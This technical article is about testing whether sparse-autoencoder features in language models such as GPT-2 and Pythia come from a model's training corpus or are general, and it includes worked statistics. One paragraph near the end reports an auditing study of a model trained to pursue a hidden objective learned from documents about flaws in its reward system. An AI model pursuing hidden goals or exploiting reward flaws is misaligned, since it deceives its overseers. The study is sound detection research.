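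Ognev and colleagues also tested the dictionary on Wikipedia, which they had not used to train it. The median correlation was 0.72, and they conclude that the agreement comes from the models and not from shared training text. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that the agreement extends to text outside the dictionary's training data. The models' own training corpora were unchanged, and all four probably included Wikipedia.

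The separately trained dictionaries are better evidence about the effect of changing the model, because they were not constrained to match. The table compares their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Study | What changed | Typical best-match correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Dictionary's seed | 0.81 |
| Wang and colleagues | Dictionary's and model's seeds | 0.76 |
| Wang and colleagues | Architecture, with the same corpus and tokenizer | 0.74 |
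| Ognev and colleagues | Dictionary's seed | 0.77 |
| Ognev and colleagues | Model family, including corpus and tokenizer | 0.45 |

Changing the architecture but not the corpus lowered the correlation by 0.07 relative to changing only the dictionary seed, while changing the whole model family lowered it by 0.32. Changing the family also changed the tokenizer, the developer's training methods and the model's size, so the larger drop is consistent with a large corpus effect but can't be attributed to the corpus alone. The studies also differ in their dictionaries and in how they searched for matches. Wang and colleagues searched every layer of the other model, which gives each feature more chances of a good match, while Ognev and colleagues searched only one layer.

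### Features found in only one family

Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for differences between models using a crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models at once and gives each feature a direction in both. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, for the same reason that a shared dictionary does. They therefore reserved part of the crosscoder for each model, so that a feature in Llama's part could help reconstruct only Llama's activations. On artificial data, this recovered more of the features that truly belonged to one model, but usually also produced more false positives.

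Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama's part of the dictionary and one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen's. To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they fitted a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then added the original direction to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second's, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. Both features received the highest score for exclusivity.

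A corpus could produce such differences, but so could later training on how to answer political questions. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say which is responsible. They also point out that Llama may still represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions without a single direction like Qwen's. In a second comparison, a similar party feature appeared in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so the result isn't independent evidence.

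The party feature appeared in all three runs with different seeds, and the American one in two. Most features in the reserved parts corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers chose which features to study by screening the explanations for potentially concerning ones, so they would have passed over a feature for a cookie notice or a page template. A search for traces of a corpus would start with the features they passed over. It should also use models without chat training, to rule out one of the competing explanations.

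### What "any sufficiently capable model" leaves out

A feature can usefully be called general if any sufficiently capable model will learn it when its corpus contains the pattern often enough. People often leave out the condition about the corpus, but almost no feature fits the definition without it, because a model can learn only from what its corpus contains. For example, a model trained without any base64 has no reason to learn how base64 strings continue, however large it is. GPT-2's advertisement feature could be general in this conditional sense and still be corpus-specific.

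Modern corpora share so much text that it is easy to mistake a feature learned from that shared text for one that language models need in general. FineWeb-Edu and the largest component of the Pile both come from Common Crawl, and most developers train on web pages and public code. If four models all have a feature for ad breaks, they may all have learned it from the same news sites, in which case they are not four independent pieces of evidence that language models in general need it.

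The best-known argument for expecting agreement anyway is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that different models learn from data about the same world, so their internal representations should become more alike as the models improve. Lan and colleagues cite Huh's finding that vision and language models converge as they grow and as training methods improve. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two language models, because images and text are very different data.

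Researchers dispute the extent of the convergence. *Back into Plato's cave*, a 2026 challenge by A. Sophia Koepke and colleagues, re-examines convergence between different kinds of data at scale. Ognev and colleagues cite this challenge, treat the hypothesis as background, and claim only that one dictionary can serve the models they tested.

Even strong convergence between models would not answer most questions about individual features. Two models could arrange animals, countries and emotions in nearly the same way while only one had a feature for the "RELATED VIDEOS" line on a news page. That difference would barely affect a measure of overall similarity. The argument that models converge because their data describe the same world also applies better to animals than to page templates, which depend on the software that publishers use.

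Paulo and Belrose conclude from the differences between seeds that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, whether every capable model has a particular feature may be the wrong question, because even one model doesn't have a fixed list of features. Researchers can still ask whether other models detect ad breaks and use that information to predict the next word, even if no single feature in each dictionary fully accounts for this behavior.

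### Separating capability from exposure

Training models of several sizes on both twin corpora can show whether a feature is missing because a model is too weak or because its corpus lacks the pattern. If the feature appears at every size with the pattern and at no size without it, exposure explains the difference. If it appears only in the larger models, but on both corpora, capability explains the difference. If it appears only in the larger models trained on the pattern, it requires both exposure and capability.

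Pythia provides half of this experiment, because its eight sizes trained on the same text in the same order. Researchers could also use its saved checkpoints to compare a fully trained small model with a larger model at the earlier training step where the larger one reached the same prediction loss. The larger model would have trained on fewer examples of the pattern by then. If it already had the feature, the small model's extra exposure would not be what produced the feature. In this comparison, a dictionary too small for the larger model could miss a rare feature that the model has.

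Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, offer some evidence on how model size affects prediction. They compared models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters in the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families, looking for kinds of text that one size predicts better than the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder on descriptions of words in context combined with the probabilities that the two models gave those words, so its features describe differences in prediction, not the models' internal activity.

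The larger models were better at predicting rare styles of text, such as archaic spelling and vernacular speech. The sizes also differed on conventions as narrow as the double commas that separate rows in church registers. If dictionaries follow the same pattern, a more capable model may have more features for the oddities of its corpus, because it can learn patterns that a smaller model cannot. A feature that appears only in large models could then be at least as corpus-specific as one that appears in GPT-2 small.

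## Reaching a verdict on a feature and on a dictionary

No single test can assign a feature to one of the four classes, but a combination of results can rule out some classes. The table below shows the pattern expected for each class and the results that are inconclusive.

| Test | Class 1: structure an untrained network passes on | Class 2: learned from one kind of text | Class 3: general concept, detail set by the corpus | Class 4: general | Undecided if |
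|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Any | High | High | Any | The feature is active in only a few documents |
| New dictionary, trained on other text that contains the pattern | Reappears | Reappears | Reappears, perhaps broader or split | Reappears | It disappears |
| Untrained networks | Several have a match | No match | No match | No match | There are too few networks |
| Removing the feature | Any effect | Expected words become less likely | Expected words become less likely | Expected words become less likely | Nothing changes |
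| New seeds | Usually reappears | Reappears | Reappears, perhaps broader or split | Reappears | It disappears in most runs |
| Capable models trained on different corpora | Any | Missing where the pattern is rare | A broader feature takes its place | Same trigger and same effect | All the models learned from the same relevant text |

Only two of these tests separate the classes. The test with untrained networks separates class 1 from the rest, and the test with models trained on different corpora separates classes 2, 3 and 4 from each other. The other four tests check whether the feature is real, its description is right and the model uses it.

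A feature can therefore do well on most of the tests and remain undecided. For example, both models known to have the "pone" feature were trained on the Pile, so the best available verdict is "undecided, probably class 2". A provisional verdict like this is useful as long as it names the missing test.

### Which tests to run first

Retraining dictionaries for GPT-2 small costs little. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom estimated that 20 hours on a rented GPU cost about $10 in early 2024. At that rate, a dictionary that takes three hours to train costs about $1.50.

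| Step | Cost | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read examples from the whole activation range and try new text | Minutes | No single description fits |
| 2. Measure enrichment and coverage | One run over labelled text | The feature is active in too few documents |
| 3. Remove the feature | A few more runs | The aim is only to explain this model |
| 4. Look for matches in public dictionaries for other models | No training | Models with very different corpora have the same feature, with the same effect |
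| 5. Train three dictionaries on the original text and three on other text | 18 hours, about $9 | The feature rarely reappears |
| 6. Train dictionaries on 19 untrained networks | 57 hours, about $29 | Several networks have an equally good match |
| 7. Train twin models on different corpora | Far more than all the other steps together | The budget runs out |

Step 6 can end early. With 19 untrained networks, a single match as good as the trained model's raises the p-value to 2/20, or 0.10, so the feature has already failed at the 0.05 level. A few more such matches would make class 1 the likely verdict.

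Researchers can also stop testing when no further result would change what they do next. For example, someone who wants to know why GPT-2 produced a particular word needs to know whether the feature affected that word, not whether other models have it.

### A sponsored-content feature in GPT-2

Feature 4940 is in the same layer 9 dictionary as GPT-2's advertisement feature, number 45. Neuronpedia gives feature 4940 two machine-written labels, "advertisements and sponsored content" and "sections related to advertisements or promotional content". It is active on about 1,500 tokens in the site's sample, or 0.048%. The tokens it promotes most include "Story", "SPONSORED", "Advertisement", "VERTISEMENT", "Quotes" and "Stock".

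"VERTISEMENT" is "ADVERTISEMENT" without the "AD". Because such a long fragment has its own token, capitalised ad labels must have been common in the text used to build the vocabulary. This suggests that WebText contained them too, but it doesn't show what a model trained without them would have learned.

The logit weights fit the labels, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens. A feature that only detects the word "Advertisement" could also raise the score for "Advertisement" as the next token. The higher score for "Story" is better evidence if the feature produces it just before lines such as "Story continues below", which the example passages could confirm.

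The page reports none of the six tests in the decision table. The first step would be to measure how often the feature is active near ad labels and how often elsewhere, using passages of at most 128 tokens, the length on which Bloom trained the dictionary. The next would be to remove the feature and check whether the model becomes less likely to predict "SPONSORED", "Advertisement", and, after "AD", "VERTISEMENT".

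The removal test should also cover feature 45, alone and together with feature 4940, because the two features may each capture part of the same pattern.

A feature in another model counts as a match only if the two features' activations correlate on the same text. A similar label is not enough. For example, Neuronpedia labels a feature of Gemma-2-9B-IT, one of Google's chat models, "references to advertisements and their characteristics". An essay about television commercials would fit that label even though it contains no ad breaks.

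For now, the best verdict on feature 4940 is "undecided, probably class 2". The main alternative is class 3, which would be right if models trained on other text have a broader feature for interruptions.

### A GPL feature in Pythia

Feature 27939 belongs to a dictionary trained on activations from Pythia-70M-deduped, taken after the second of the model's six layers. Its Neuronpedia label, written by a single model, is "mention of the GNU General Public License" (GPL), a common licence for free software. The feature is active on 0.049% of tokens in the display corpus, which omits about a quarter of the Pile. If it is never active in the omitted part, its frequency in the full Pile would be closer to 0.037%.

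The tokens the feature raises most only slightly support the label. "bsd" is the name of another family of software licences, and "behalf" and "harmless" are common in legal text. But the list also contains "assed", "bage", "woods" and the Spanish word "sentido". Because this is an early layer, the weights may be a poor guide to the feature's eventual effect.

It would help to test the label on GPL notices, other licences, and sentences about GNU software that don't mention a licence. If the feature is active on "GNU" in all contexts, it may be a single-token feature, which an untrained network could also have. The untrained-network test is therefore more urgent here than for feature 4940, whose layer is much further from the input.

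Two features in Google's Gemma models look like possible matches. The first, in Gemma-2-9B-IT, also has a label about the GPL. However, Neuronpedia lists it as active on 0.762% of tokens, about 16 times as often as the Pythia feature on the same display corpus. That is about one token in 130, far too many for mentions of one licence, so the label is probably too narrow. The feature's dictionary was also trained on a version of the Pile, so a match there would be poor evidence that the feature is independent of that corpus.

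The second is a feature of Gemma-2B, from a dictionary trained on OpenWebText. According to Neuronpedia, the ten tokens it raises most are all forms of "license" or "licence". This suggests that a model with a different training corpus also represents licences in general, but not that it has a separate feature for the GPL.

The provisional verdict for feature 27939 is therefore "undecided, perhaps class 3". Class 3 would mean that many models represent licences, and that the large amount of code in the Pile led to a separate feature for one particular licence. Classes 1 and 2 also remain possible. Testing for class 1 would require training dictionaries on untrained networks, and testing for class 2 would require comparing models trained on different amounts of code.

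### Estimating the share for a whole dictionary

Testing all 24,576 features in a dictionary would take too long, but a random sample can be used to estimate the share that would pass. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used this approach to estimate how many features were interpretable, with researchers inspecting 30 random live features from each layer of GPT-2 small. The share was often above 80%, though the paper warns that the sample is small and human judgement may be flawed. If 24 of 30 features pass, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole dictionary runs from 63% to 90%.

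To estimate what share of a dictionary's features are corpus-specific, researchers should draw the sample before looking at any features, and only from features that are active at least occasionally. In Bloom's dictionaries, these make up 80% of the features at layer 0 and 100% at layer 9.

Two people then classify each feature without seeing each other's answers or the machine-written labels. Both should have the same evidence, including examples from the whole activation range and the results of any tests. Mixing in some features from an untrained network's dictionary also helps, because if the labellers put many of these in class 2, their other judgements are suspect.

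Here is an invented example. Two people classify 100 features. Both call 14 of them corpus-specific, the first person alone chooses another 6, and the second alone chooses another 4. They agree on 90 features, but some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two people chose 20 and 18 features, so $p_e$ is $0.20 \times 0.18 + 0.80 \times 0.82$, or 0.69, and kappa is about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

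After discussing the ten disagreements, they settle on 18 corpus-specific features. The usual textbook interval for a share is unreliable, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show. With a sample of 100, an interval that should contain the true share 95% of the time does so 95.2% of the time if the share is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

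$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.18$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, this gives an interval of roughly 12% to 27%. In a dictionary of 24,576 features, that would be about 2,900 to 6,600. A sample of around 630 would narrow the interval to about three percentage points on either side.

Undecided features count as not corpus-specific in the interval. Suppose 22 of the 100 features were undecided. If all 22 were corpus-specific, the share would be 40%, with an interval of 31% to 50%. The researchers should report both extremes, since the evidence is compatible with any share from 12% to 50%.

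The interval also ignores labelling mistakes. If the labellers recognise 90% of corpus-specific features but wrongly include 10% of the others, a true share of 10% would produce an observed share of 18%:

$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.18$$

The true share would then lie outside the interval. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

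Finally, the estimate applies to one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that many features change with the seed, so a second dictionary could give a different share. Researchers making a claim about the model should sample from several dictionaries.

### Weighting by activation frequency

A simple share counts a feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens as much as one that is active on every tenth token. Weighting each feature by its activation frequency $a_i$ gives a different measure:

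$$S_w = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

Here $C$ is the set of corpus-specific features. The simple share is the chance that a feature picked at random from the dictionary is corpus-specific. The weighted share is the same chance for a feature picked at random from those active across a text.

The weighted and unweighted shares can differ widely. At layer 9 of GPT-2, about 71 of the 24,576 features are active on an average token, so the average activation frequency is 0.29%. Feature 4940 is active a sixth as often. If all 18 corpus-specific features in the invented sample were as rare as feature 4940, and the sample as a whole averaged 0.29%, the weighted share would be 3%.

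One very frequent feature could reverse this. If one of the 18 were instead active on 5% of tokens, the weighted share would rise to about 17%. The Wilson interval doesn't apply to a weighted sum, so researchers should resample the 100 features many times, with replacement, and see how much the weighted share varies. Alternatively, they can draw features with probability proportional to their frequency. The weighted share is then an ordinary proportion of the sample, and the Wilson interval applies.

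Activation frequencies depend on the text, so any weighted figure should name the text on which researchers measured them.

### Reporting a verdict

A report on a feature should name the corpora used to train the tokenizer, the model and the dictionary, as well as the display corpus. It should also give the dictionary's type, size and seed. The dictionary's corpus is easy to overlook, but *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the study of refusal in a small Qwen model, shows that changing it can determine whether a single feature captures a concept.

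The mix of text within a corpus matters too. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists its dictionary corpus as 74% English, 8% German, 7% Spanish, 7% French and 4% Italian. These five languages had fewer language-specific features than the other languages in the study, the opposite of what one would expect from the frequency argument alone. Readers can see this discrepancy only because the paper published the mix.

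Claims should cover only the models that researchers tested. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers still don't know how far conclusions carry over from one model family to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, identifies a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and a claim can fail to carry over when any of the three changes.

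Trott's own experiment varied the random seed and the model size. It followed attention heads that focus on the preceding token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their position in the network varied more. This is good evidence about Pythia models, but all 36 were trained on the Pile, so the experiment can't show whether the timing depends on the training text.

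The same caution applies to circuits, which are sets of model parts that together perform a task. If a GPT-2 circuit includes a feature that may be corpus-specific, researchers should repeat the finding on a model trained on a different corpus before claiming that it holds for language models in general. Pythia is a convenient choice, but its corpus shares web text with GPT-2's, so the two models could agree on a circuit that involves ad breaks because of that shared text. Researchers should also look for the same function rather than the same feature, because the second model may use a broader feature or several narrower ones.

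### When corpus-specific features are useful

An explanation of a model should include the model's corpus-specific features. If GPT-2 uses feature 4940 to predict "SPONSORED", explaining that prediction without the feature is wrong, even if no other model has a similar one.

They can also help people audit training data. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B to search 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open chat model. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts tended to occur with features for hope in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

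Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, even in answers to some coding questions, particularly those that had several parts and featured a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, never used it. This is close to the comparison needed to call a feature corpus-specific, although the two models' fine-tuning differed in many other ways.

Jiang and colleagues applied the same method to 5,000 documents from the Pile. Features for questions and answers occurred with features for software in Stack Exchange discussions, and features for biography occurred with features for category lists in Wikipedia articles. This could be a way to find distinct kinds of page in OpenWebText, whose documents have no source labels.

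Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded by finding the small set of documents that had taught the model about flaws in its reward system. One successful technique was to look for features highly active on those documents. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but the researchers concluded that a simpler search for text with similar meaning could have found the same documents.

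Other interpretability tools can also trace a model's habits to its training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method for training Claude to explain its own activations in words. It reports that these explanations helped researchers find the training data that led an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

### Common errors

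One error is to discard a feature because it looks odd, as the base64 feature for encoded ASCII text did at first. Doing so before drawing a sample would also bias the estimate of the share of features that are corpus-specific, since traces of page templates and file formats often look odd.

The opposite error is to call a feature general because it is easy to label. Even untrained networks produce many features with clear labels, and a feature with a good label score may not reappear in another dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, some dictionaries trained on a small fraction of the usual data scored higher on automated interpretability than those trained on 500 million tokens, although many of their features had no close match in the larger run.

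The label may also be wrong. Neuronpedia gives one feature of Gemma-2-2B two labels that the same language model wrote using different methods. One is "words related to the internet, advertising, and content marketing", and the other is "Foreign words". A researcher who saw only the first might add the feature to a list of advertising features found across models, even though it may have nothing to do with advertising.
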